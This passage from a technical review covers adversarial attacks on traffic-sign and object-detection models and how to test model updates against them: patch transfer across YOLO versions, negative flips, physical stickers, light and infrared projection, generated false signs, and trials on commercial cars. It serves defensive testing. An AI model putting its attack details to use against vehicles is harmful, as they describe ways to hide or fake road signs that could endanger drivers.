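A patch designed for one model version may still work after an upgrade. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) made ten patches for each of 28 detectors and tried every patch on every detector. The detectors included YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and the transformer RT-DETR. Each patch covered part of a person and was meant to hide them from the detector.

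Patches computed on larger models generally transferred better than those from smaller models in the same family. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the most transferable patches and were also the most resistant to patches from other families. Upgrading from YOLOv7 to a large YOLOv10 would therefore have helped against old patches, but an attacker who made the same upgrade would also have had a better surrogate for computing new ones. Patches from the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly, so a tester who used only those would have overestimated the robustness of every other detector.

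Bayer and colleagues also included plain grey patches as a control. Every detector was sensitive to mid-grey, possibly because developers often fill empty areas of training images with that shade. Without a control like this, a tester can mistake the effect of covering an object for the effect of the adversarial pattern.

An attacker may not need to know which YOLO version a product uses. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, trained six YOLO models, two each from versions 3, 5 and 8, on each of seven combinations of ship images. They used each of the 42 resulting detectors to attack all 42, which gave 1,764 attacks at ε = 8/255. Across all the attacks, the tiny YOLOv3 was the weakest surrogate. In the 1,332 attacks where surrogate and target shared no training data, the choice of YOLO model made no statistically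 significant difference (p = 0.76). This gives a defender no reason to rely on a version mismatch for protection, though it doesn't prove that the models were equally good surrogates.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Even when an update raises the average score, it can break cases that used to work. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea from clean images to attacked ones. For m test images, they define the rate of robustness negative flips as:

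RNF = (1/m) · (number of images j where old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the correct label for image j, x′ⱼ is the attack on that image computed against the old version, and x″ⱼ is the attack computed against the new one. An image counts as a flip if the attacker could not find a working perturbation before the update but can find one after it.

Suppose a team attacks 1,000 images. The old version gets 600 right and the new one 650, but 60 of the original 600 are now wrong:

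| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 290 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The average rises by five points because the update fixes 110 cases and breaks 60. The negative flip rate is 6% of all images, or 10% of the cases that used to work. Whether the update is acceptable depends on what those 60 images show. The team may release it if they are parking signs, but if 40 of them are stop signs, the new version is worse on the signs that matter most.

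Angioni and colleagues attacked seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench on 2,000 images each at ε = 8/255, then treated every pair as a possible update. Whenever the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images were still negative flips, which the old model classified correctly under attack but the new one did not. In one update, accuracy under attack rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images. The new model correctly classified 144 images that the old one had misclassified, but misclassified 126 that the old one had classified correctly.

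Some apparent flips may come from the attack rather than the update, since many attacks start from a random point and can miss a perturbation on one run that they find on another. Running the attack twice on the old version, with different random starts, estimates this noise. If 1% of images change from right to wrong between the two runs, a flip rate of 1.5% after an update is weak evidence of a regression.

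Negative flips are especially likely when an update adds classes, as when a sign recogniser expands to a new country. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2026) that each extra class leaves less room between the existing ones, so small shifts in the boundaries change more answers. In their ImageNet test, an update that added classes raised the error rate on the original classes by only 2.8 points, from 25.6% to 28.4%, but 9.2% of the images were negative flips. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 14.0%.

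Their remedy adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training, which forces the model to separate the old classes by a wider margin. The model also learns from the old version and from an ordinary model trained on all the classes. The method cut negative flips to 6.1% on ImageNet and 9.3% on CIFAR-100 without raising the overall error rate. These results are for clean images, so they don't show whether the wider margins also help under attack.

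### Training the new version to keep what worked

Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), the method Angioni and colleagues propose, tries to prevent negative flips under attack. It starts from a new model that is already more robust than the old one, and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples with a loss of three parts:

γ · L(f(x′), y) + α · D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β · c · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

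The model in training is f, and D measures the squared distance between two models' outputs. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps f close to f_new, the new model before fine-tuning, so that f doesn't lose robustness. The third pulls f towards the old model only where the old model was right, because c is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

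The researchers tested RCAT on ten updates with high flip rates. They compared it with positive-congruent training, an earlier method that imitates the old model on clean images, and with a variant of that method that trains on adversarial examples. The table gives the average change in percentage points compared with simply installing the new model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Fine-tuning method | Error on clean images | Negative flips on clean images | Error under attack | Negative flips under attack |
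|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same with adversarial examples | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

RCAT was the only method that reduced negative flips under attack, but only slightly, from an average of about 4.9% to 4.7%, a difference of fewer than four images in 2,000. The rate fell in seven of the ten updates and rose in three. RCAT's clearer benefit was reducing flips on clean images by a third while leaving robustness almost unchanged. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that RCAT reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it, so a team that uses it still has to test for flips.

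The results for positive-congruent training show that a routine update can make a model less robust while improving its accuracy on clean images. In the worst case, the training cut the error on clean images from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised the error under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. A release process that checked only accuracy and negative flips on clean images would have rated this update as a large improvement.

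### A release procedure

These steps turn the comparison into a routine:

1. Record both versions in full, including weights, preprocessing, precision and library releases.
2. Run both on the same clean images and list the negative flips.
3. Replay the stored attack images from earlier tests on the new version.
4. Compute new attacks against the new version, covering every route in the threat model.
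5. Compare the two versions case by case, broken down by class, object size and type of attack.
6. Apply a release threshold that the team set before seeing the results.
7. Store the new attack images, the settings and the result for every case, including the attacks that failed.

The attacks in step 4 should use at least as many iterations, restarts and queries as in the last test. If the update adds a filter or changes a voting rule, the team also needs an adaptive attack that accounts for the change. For transfer attacks, the surrogates should include earlier versions of the product, since an attacker may have a copy of one.

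Versions of a detector are most naturally compared object by object. A negative flip then occurs when the new version misses or mislabels a real sign that the old version found and labelled correctly. The team should count new false signs separately, because they don't correspond to any real object. In a car, the comparison is worth repeating on what the dashboard shows, since the software between the detector and the display may hide some flips or cause others.

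Given the rates Angioni and colleagues found, a threshold of zero flips would block nearly every release. A workable rule might allow flips on up to 2% of attacked images overall and none on stop signs or speed limits. The second condition means little without enough test cases, since the true flip rate could still be 1% even if a test of 300 independent attacked stop signs found no flips. A team may also weight flips by their consequences, since reading a stop sign as a speed limit is worse than missing a parking sign.

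Replaying an image takes one pass through the model, so a team can do it for every internal build. At OSFD's 44 seconds per image, computing new attacks for 1,000 images would take about 12 hours on one graphics card. That is reasonable for each release candidate but not for every small change to the code.

The testing tools need fixed versions too. Otherwise, a change in the attack software can look like a change in the model. *Foolbox*, an attack library by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), uses version numbers of the form major.minor.patch. A new minor number can mean that benchmark results have changed, while a new patch number means that they haven't. Results for two models are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same major and minor release for both. Rauber and colleagues also ask testers to report the input images, the attacks, any non-default settings, the definition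 of success and the distance measure. A team that upgrades its attack library should rerun the old model with the new tools before comparing.

### Why replayed attacks flatter a new version

Replaying stored attacks is quick and shows whether images or stickers that attackers have already made will still work. But it is a badly biased measure of robustness, for two reasons.

One source of bias in comparing model versions is the choice of test images. Teams tend to keep only the attacks that succeeded against the old version. The old version scores zero on these images, so the new version can only match or beat it. Testing on them can't reveal negative flips, which are images that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Storing the failed attacks as well removes this source of bias.

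The stored perturbations were also computed for the old weights. Any retraining moves the decision boundaries, and some of the stored images then fall on the correct side by luck. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on clean images alone helped YOLOv3 in the CEA benchmark. An attacker can remove this gain by computing a new perturbation for the new weights.

The success rates of replayed and new attacks are therefore worth reporting together. If replayed attacks succeed on 15% of images and new ones on 70%, the new version stops most of the old attack images but isn't robust. The replay rate will stay low only until attackers update their surrogate models.

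### Is changing versions itself a defence?

If old attacks work less well on new versions, a company could change versions as a defense. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* for a company whose model has leaked. After each leak, the company replaces the leaked version with another that does the same task. Ordinary retraining from a new random start doesn't help much, because models trained on the same data tend to have similar weaknesses.

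Hidden training deliberately makes model versions differ from one another. For each version, the developers add artificial images to the training data of the class they want to protect. These images are unrelated to the task and their features lie far from those of the real data, so each version learns different irrelevant patterns. The developers train 50 candidates this way, then build a sequence by repeatedly choosing the candidate that best resists attacks computed on all the versions already chosen. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only slightly lower, at 91.4% compared with 92.1% for an ordinary model.

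The method worked well against an attacker with one earlier version. Attacks that succeeded on that version also succeeded on another version in the sequence 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on images of skin cancer and 2% on faces. An attacker who collected all the earlier versions did much better. Attacks computed on the first seven versions together succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. Adding a filter to detect inputs computed on earlier versions reduced this to 22.5%.

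Google's experience with a deployed file-type detector supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining the detector cut the success rate of transferred attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several surrogate models could regain most of the lost success.

Changing versions therefore delays an attacker, but each leaked version shortens the delay from the next one. This defense suits a cloud service, which can replace its model in minutes and may never leak more than one or two versions. It works less well for cars, because every version the manufacturer ships reaches customers, and an attacker can keep an old unit for years.

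Hidden training also conflicts with avoiding negative flips, because RCAT trains the new version to imitate the old one, whereas hidden training is meant to make the two respond differently to attacks. A version that stays close to its predecessor may inherit some of its weaknesses. Neither study measured this trade-off, so a team that uses RCAT should check whether attacks computed on the old version transfer more easily to the new one.

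### The altered 35 mph sign

A case from commercial cars shows why the version matters. In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that they had used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the sign as 85 mph. When a driver switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked.

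Both cars used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. McAfee's researchers also tried a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, which didn't appear to make the mistake, though they described this testing as very limited. They added that Tesla's latest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and didn't seem to read traffic signs at all then. The finding therefore applies to one generation of camera, not to Teslas in general. Mobileye objected that the altered sign could also mislead a person, which is a fair point about whether the sign counts as an adversarial example, but not about whether the car should have accelerated.

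The researchers developed their alterations on the older camera system and then tried the same ones on the newer version. The result suggests that the newer version no longer had one particular weakness. To find out whether it had new weaknesses, they would have needed to design attacks specifically for it.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules relate to updates and robustness. Two are conditions of type approval, the official permission that many countries require before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle model.

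| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers of cars, vans, lorries and buses, and of trailers with electronic control units, in countries that apply it | A certified system for managing cybersecurity, a risk assessment and security tests for each vehicle type, and monitoring for attacks after sale |
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturers of vehicles that can receive software updates, in countries that apply it | A certified system for managing updates, records that identify each software version, and a check of whether an update affects approved functions or safety |
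| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers of safety-related AI for mass-produced road vehicles, if they choose to follow it or a customer requires it | A safety process that runs from the AI system's requirements and data to testing and monitoring on the road |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems for the EU market | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |

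The European Union has applied UN Regulations 155 and 156 to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States applies neither. Regulation 156 comes closest to version-aware validation because it requires manufacturers to assess an update's effects before releasing it. However, it sets no robustness score and doesn't require them to compare versions on attacked images. Regulation 155 leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A manufacturer could use version-aware validation as evidence under both regulations.

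ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, a type of document ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It is voluntary and deals mainly with unsafe behaviour caused by an AI system's own errors and limitations, not with deliberate attacks.

Article 15 is the only one of the four that names adversarial examples. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. High-risk systems include some kinds of remote biometric identification and AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

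Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the sign recogniser in a car. Vehicles fall under the EU's type-approval law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. For other systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of August 2026 for the uses it lists and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply.

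## Testing against printed signs, stickers and light

Most of the defences so far reduce the damage from small changes to pixel values. Someone who alters a real sign isn't restricted to small changes, so a model can score well at ε = 8/255 and still misread a sign with tape on it.

### Why a pixel budget doesn't cover a sticker

Suppose a classifier reads each sign as an image of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift every value by up to 8 steps, which gives an ℓ2 distance of at most 443. A black sticker of 7 × 7 pixels on a white background changes only 147 values, but by 255 steps each, for a distance of 3,092. A lamp that brightens half the image by 40 steps gives a distance of 1,568. Adversarial training at 8/255 includes no changes as large as these.

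Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested defenses on 40 images of stop signs with digitally simulated stickers, giving the attacker full access to the model. They trained classifiers against per-pixel attacks, using several limits on how much each pixel could change. Even the best of these classifiers was less than 50% accurate under the stronger sticker attacks, while randomized smoothing kept accuracy slightly above 60%.

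In a parallel test on faces, a model adversarially trained with budgets of up to 16 steps kept 73.6% accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 8/255, while an ordinary model fell to zero. But every adversarially trained version fell below 40% when the attacker put a strong pattern on glasses frames, which covered 6.5% of the image. Wu and colleagues concluded that the budget represented the physical attack poorly.

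Their remedy keeps adversarial training but changes the attack inside the loop:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the training image and find the position that raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD inside the rectangle, with a very large budget, and leave the rest of the image alone.
3. Train the model on the result with the correct label.

With rectangles covering about 5% of the image, the classifier kept more than 90% accuracy under the strong sticker attacks. Choosing the rectangles' positions with a faster search gave about 85% accuracy. The classifier still classified every clean stop sign correctly, but its accuracy on all 16 kinds of sign was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the undefended model.

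The rectangle's position and contents have to vary during training. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), training face-recognition models on images with one sticker helped against that sticker, but changed the success rate of a different sticker by at most 3.06 percentage points.

Several small stickers can also reduce accuracy more than one large one. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) trained a classifier on rectangles and then attacked it with four stickers that together covered about 5% of the image. Accuracy was 67.5% under this attack, the strongest they compared. Their images and sign classes differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the drop from 90% doesn't directly measure the effect of using several stickers. Still, a team that trains on single rectangles should test with several stickers.

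### The stop-sign experiment of 2017

The sticker attack in these tests comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed one pattern that had to work in many photographs of the same sign, by minimising:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*)

The photographs xᵢ show the sign from different distances and angles, and Tᵢ shifts the pattern to match each view. The mask M confines the pattern δ to areas shaped like graffiti. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and y* is the label the attacker wants, here "speed limit 45".

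Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on LISA-CNN, a classifier they had built and to which the attack had full access. Pavlitska and colleagues later found this classifier design the easiest of eight to attack. In the laboratory test by Eykholt's team, one sticker design produced the chosen error in all 15 images, each taken from a different combination of distance and angle. The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it and scored every tenth frame. The same sticker design succeeded in 84.8% of those frames.

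The 100% figure therefore comes from 15 photographs. A second design, which looked like graffiti, succeeded in 10 of the 15 (66.7%). All five failures came at 5 or 10 feet (1.5 or 3 metres), when a car has almost reached the sign. The design worked every time at 15 feet or more, so the average understates the danger.

The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With partly random crops, the first design produced the chosen error 70% of the time and some error 90%. A real system has to find the sign before classifying it. Eykholt and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which altered signs failed to fool object detectors, but they report that an improved version of their own attack later fooled a YOLO detector.

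### A physical test procedure

Eykholt and colleagues proposed their two stages, stationary and moving, as a general method because no standard one existed. Later studies added measured light levels and complete videos. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Record the unaltered sign under every condition in the plan. Count an attack only where the model reads the unaltered sign correctly.
2. Print the pattern at full size, or project it, and prepare a control without the pattern, such as a plain sticker or a plain spot of light.
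3. Photograph the sign from a grid of distances and angles.
4. Measure the light on the sign's surface with a lux meter, and repeat the test in sunlight, under cloud and at night with headlights.
5. Drive past at several speeds, starting beyond the distance at which the model first reads the sign.
6. Run the complete system on every frame, without cropping by hand, and record the label, the confidence and the distance.
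7. Repeat the test with several patterns, with the defence on and off.

The first step gives the success rate that Eykholt and colleagues used:

success rate = (views where the clean sign is read correctly and the attack works) / (views where the clean sign is read correctly)

Without this control, a tester would attribute errors caused by glare or distance to the attack. The control also matters because an attack may not need an elaborate pattern. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studies plain black or white stickers that an attacker places at the same spot on every sign, without tailoring them to any particular sign.

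Scoring every frame lets the team apply any decision rule afterwards, such as a majority vote or three detections in a row. It also shows at what distances the attack works. In one test of a printed false stop sign, the detector YOLOv4 reported the sign in 64% of frames on average, but the rate was 100% within 10 metres and 17% at 25 to 30 metres. The average alone doesn't show this difference, which determines how much time a car has to react.

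The next table shows how much of the procedure three studies covered. The two later ones appear in detail below.

| Study | Distances and angles | Light on the sign | Moving test | Frames scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 1.5–12 m, 0–60° | Not controlled | Up to 32 km/h, from 76 m | Every tenth |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 4–9 m, 10–27° | About 1,000 lux | 10 and 30 km/h, from 30 m | All |
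| Ma and colleagues | 0–30 m, several angles | 80, 7,000 and 18,000 lux | Approach from 30 m, speed not given | All |

None of these papers reports a test at main-road speed. At 30 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in 3.6 seconds, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108 frames. At 100 km/h, it records only 32 over the same distance, with more motion blur. Fewer frames mean fewer chances for the attack to cause an error and fewer for the model to correct one, and slow tests can't show which effect is larger. At any speed, a team should count each pass as a single trial.

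### Patches of ordinary light

Light leaves no trace on a sign for an inspector to find, and it can fool a model even when there is no attacker. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, studied round patches of light like those from a mirror or torch. They trained a network to simulate the light on a given sign, then searched for a harmful position and size using only the classifier's scores. With 120 queries per image, the search succeeded on 61% to 82% of daytime images, depending on the classifier. In a small physical test, they fooled a classifier on all four real signs they tried, by day and by night.

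They also tested four defences on the daytime images. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent for two classifiers on each dataset:

| Classifier | No defence | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding | Purifying network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, first | 65 | 61 | 67 | 68 | 18 |
| GTSRB, second | 61 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 17 |
| LISA, first | 82 | 76 | 76 | 78 | 21 |
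| LISA, second | 73 | 68 | 77 | 77 | 12 |

The purifying network is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. This network and the other two filters gave little protection here. The attack's success rate rose in seven of the 12 tests and never fell by more than six points. All three are designed for faint, detailed perturbations, whereas a patch of light is large and smooth. Adversarial training worked far better because Hsiao and colleagues trained on the light patterns themselves.

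Hsiao and colleagues don't report the trained classifiers' accuracy on clean images, so any loss of accuracy from the training is unknown. They also tested the defences only on daytime images, although the undefended classifiers did worse at night, when the attack succeeded 87% to 99% of the time. A team that follows their approach should train and test on both day and night images. The training may be useful even without an attacker, since low sun and headlights can produce similar patches of light.

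### Light that only the camera sees

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. A filter in front of the sensor would block it, but car makers often leave the filter out because it adds cost and makes the camera work less well in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto signs. In stationary outdoor tests, the patterns worked in 70% to 100% of attempts, depending on which error the attack was meant to cause. From a moving car, they worked in 80% to 99% of frames.

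The attack weakens as the surrounding light gets brighter. In simulations with one kind of sign, its success rate fell from 96% at 10 lux to 20% at 5,000 lux. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, which Zimmer and colleagues describe as bright, but Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The demonstrated threat therefore applies mainly to dusk, night and deep shade, and a defender's tests should concentrate on those conditions.

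Zimmer and colleagues tried three existing defences and one of their own, a detector that uses a segmentation model to count the separate shapes in an image of a sign. An infrared pattern adds many edges, so the detector flags any image whose count exceeds a set threshold.

| Defence | Test | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Digital | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Smoothing over a wide area | Digital | 95.4 | 67.7 |
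| Smoothing over a small area | Digital | 96.6 | 61.8 |
| Adversarial training | Digital | 98.7 | 62.9 |
| Shape counting | Stationary camera | 100 | 2.1 |
| Shape counting | Moving car | 96.6 | 25.3 |

Adversarial training helped much less in the study by Zimmer and colleagues than in the one by Hsiao and colleagues. Zimmer and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues for their training method, which suggests they trained on ordinary pixel perturbations instead of infrared patterns. If so, the difference is another case of training with the wrong perturbation budget.

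The shape counter reached an F1 score of 99% with a stationary camera. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high when a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. From a moving car, the score fell to 85% and the detector missed a quarter of the attacks, probably because distant signs are too small to segment well. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used for scoring. They also needed a different threshold for each setting, 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one. The stationary set contained only 54 unaltered images, so one false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by almost two points.

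The study also did not test an attacker who knows about the counter. Such an attacker would look for patterns with fewer shapes, and the study's digital results suggest that these exist. When any wrong label counted as success, patterns with a sixth as many squares still worked on about 90% of images.

Two other kinds of defence look unpromising against this attack. PatchCleanser, which has a mathematical guarantee against small patches, covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answer changes. On a speed-limit sign, covering a digit changes the answer even without an attack, and the infrared pattern extends over the whole sign rather than a small patch. Another defence checks for labels that flicker between frames, but in one drive the model gave the same wrong label in all but one of 163 frames.

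### Signs drawn by image generators

A printed picture can also make a detector report a sign that isn't there, as the altered logos in *DARTS* did to a classifier. Older versions of this attack adjust individual pixels, producing noisy pictures that fool one detector but not others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead guided an image generator towards pictures that a detector detects as a sign but a person sees as street art or an advertisement.

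In digital tests, adversarial pictures computed on YOLOv5 had success rates of 42% to 100% on seven other detectors. An older pixel-based attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built on, but at most 20.4% of the time on the other seven. A defender who tests only with pixel-based patterns will therefore underestimate how well a false sign can transfer to other detectors.

Printed versions of the pictures worked in 83.3% of video frames across all distances, angles and light levels. False stop signs worked less often at night (47.8%), while false speed limits stayed above 96% in all light. The pictures also fooled two commercial cars. In a driving simulator, they made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never made it stop, because their patterns were detected only at close range.

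People weren't fooled in the same way, and only 21% of 121 participants thought the picture contained a real stop sign. In a further test, the researchers removed one feature of the stop sign at a time. Without the word "STOP", people recognised 19% of the pictures as stop signs, while the detector recognised 82%. The detector relied more on shape and colour. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to pay more attention to text, which would force an attacker to include the word and so make the false sign obvious to people. This should help with stop and speed limit signs, but less with signs that carry only a symbol.

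### What a patch filter costs

Ma and colleagues also tested three filters that look for suspicious patches and remove them before the detector sees the image:

| Filter | Method | Attack success (%) | Normal signs still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds patches | 83 | 97 |
| SAC | A segmentation model marks patches and masks them | 58 | Not reported |
| NutNet | A generative model finds areas that differ from normal images | 44 | 4 |

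NutNet had the lowest attack success rate, 44%, but a car that used it would miss 96 of every 100 real signs, which is worse than the attack. A low attack success rate doesn't by itself make a defense useful, since a filter that blacked out every image would reduce the rate to zero. Even 44% is high for a filter that removes nearly all real signs.

NAPGuard preserved normal signs but seems not to have reduced the attack's success. The undefended YOLOv5 detected the false stop sign in 82% of the study's digital tests, about the same rate as with the filter, although the conditions may not have matched exactly. SAC falls between the two on attack success, but without a figure for normal signs, it is unclear whether SAC is usable. The generated pictures look natural and closely resemble real signs, so a filter tends to keep both or remove both.

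Strong blurring, noise or JPEG compression stopped some of the attacks, but reducing the number of colours did not. ContraNet, which compares the reported label with the meaning of the image, caught the false signs without text but missed some with text. None of the attacks was designed to get past a filter, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

For each defence, a team should report at least the attack's success rate and the share of normal signs that the system still reads, using the same version and settings for both. The team should also measure both over the same range of distances and light, because a filter may keep large, clear signs but remove small, dim ones.

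### Redesigning the signs

All these defences take the sign as given. Shua and colleagues asked whether a different sign would be harder to attack. Their method extends the objective of Mądry and colleagues, so that it searches for a set of sign designs S as well as the model's parameters θ:

minimise over S and θ the average, over signs made to design S, of [ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over all allowed δ ]

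The search may change the symbol inside each sign and the symbol's colour, but not the outer shape, which tells drivers whether the sign is a warning or a prohibition. For each sign, it first tries five alternative symbols, trains a model with each and keeps the symbol that gives the most robust model. It then adjusts the colours step by step while the model trains. The researchers ran the search on synthetic images of seven signs, once for per-pixel attacks at 8/255 and once for simulated stickers covering about 5% of the image. They gave the attacker full access to the model and used adversarial training with both the old and the new signs.

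| Attack | Signs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Original | 87.8 | 49.3 |
| Small pixel changes | Redesigned | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| Stickers | Original | 95.8 | 67.5 |
| Stickers | Redesigned | 97.1 | 83.9 |

Redesigning the signs raised both clean accuracy and robustness, which few defences do. Optimising the colours helped more than changing the symbols, but when the researchers assigned seven strongly different colours to the signs at random, accuracy under attack was lower than with new symbols alone. In a user study, 108 participants identified 94% of the original signs, 93% of those redesigned against stickers and 90% of those redesigned against pixel changes. They had seen a legend first, so the study shows that people can learn the new signs, but not that a driver would understand one at first sight.

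Shua and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use, and the obstacles are large. They tested seven signs, while the German benchmark alone has 43. The best colours lay near the corners of the colour space, such as pure red or pure blue. Apart from white, there are only seven corners, one for each sign in the test, so the gain may shrink as the number of signs grows. Colour-blind drivers could find the new signs harder to read. Each design also protects against only one family of attacks, and nobody has yet found one that handles both pixel changes and stickers.

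Replacing signs and agreeing on new standards would also be expensive. The changeover could take decades, during which vehicles would have to read both old and new signs, and an attacker could choose an old one. Shua and colleagues suggest that licence plates may be a more practical place to start, because they face fewer economic and policy constraints.

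## Testing inside the vehicle: what commercial systems show

A car's display can differ from its detector's raw output, so an attack that works on the detector may fail on the road. Few researchers have attacked the complete sign-recognition function in production cars, and their success rates range from about 7% to 97%.

### Three hiding attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They computed three published hiding attacks on each of two surrogate detectors, which gave six versions. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car reads both kinds, so the four cars had five sign-reading functions between them. That made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function, and they ran each one three times.

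Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported 51.6% on average, mostly against research models.

The low average is little reassurance to an owner of the vulnerable car. An attacker could use a published method on a surrogate detector to hide a stop sign from that car every time, at least under the test conditions.

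The six successes in 90 runs were also concentrated in two combinations. If every run had the same 7% chance of success, they would usually be spread over five or six combinations. An attack that truly works half the time would give mixed results in three runs 75% of the time, but every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Each attack therefore seems either to work on a given car or to fail on it, which makes the three runs somewhat more informative than they would be without this pattern.

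### How the cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the low success rate and found a design they call spatial memorization. One clue was that the car displayed a new speed limit only when it was beside the sign. A forward-facing camera can't see the sign from there, so the software must have stored an earlier detection.

To test this, the researchers let each car detect a sign, then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later. Software that only smoothed its output over a few frames would have dropped the sign within a second or so. The memory therefore seems to last until the car passes the sign's location.

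This design is useful even without an attacker, because a passing lorry or a moment of glare can block the camera's view. It also makes a hiding attack much harder. The car stores even a single correct reading, so the attacker has to keep the sign hidden during the whole approach.

The car's memory can also spoil a test. If the car has stored a sign from the previous run, it may display it again, and the tester will wrongly record that the hiding attack failed. In an appearing attack, a stored false sign could count as a second success. Ma and colleagues therefore followed a protocol that Wang's team had recommended. After each run, they drove the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear.

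### From success per frame to success per drive

Most studies report the share of frames or images in which an attack works. Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that convert this share into success against a system with memory. If the approach to a sign is divided into n stretches of road, pᵢ is the probability that the attack works in stretch i.

A hiding attack succeeds only if the car misses the sign in every stretch. If the stretches are independent, the probabilities multiply:

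SysHA = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An appearing attack fails only if the car reports no false sign in any stretch. The chance of that is the product of the individual failure rates, so the attack succeeds with probability:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attack works half the time in each of five stretches. A hiding attack must work in all five, so it succeeds on 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of drives, while an appearing attack needs to work in only one and succeeds on 96.9%.

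The same conversion greatly reduces published results. RP2, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, had an average success rate of 56.8% when the attacker had full access to the detector, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. The formula predicts a drop of about this size, since five stretches at 56.8% each would give 5.9%.

A single weak stretch can ruin a hiding attack, so the average success rate isn't enough to calculate SysHA. An attack that works 95% of the time in four stretches and 10% in the fifth averages 78%, but it hides the sign on only 8% of drives. Testers should therefore report success separately for each range of distances.

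Appearing attacks benefit from the same unevenness. YOLOv4 detected the printed false stop sign in 64% of all frames but in every frame within 10 metres, so the attack's SysAA is 100%. Ma and colleagues' results were weaker at night, but for a similar reason they expect the attack to succeed every time against a system with memory. They didn't test a car at night.

### Limits of the two metrics

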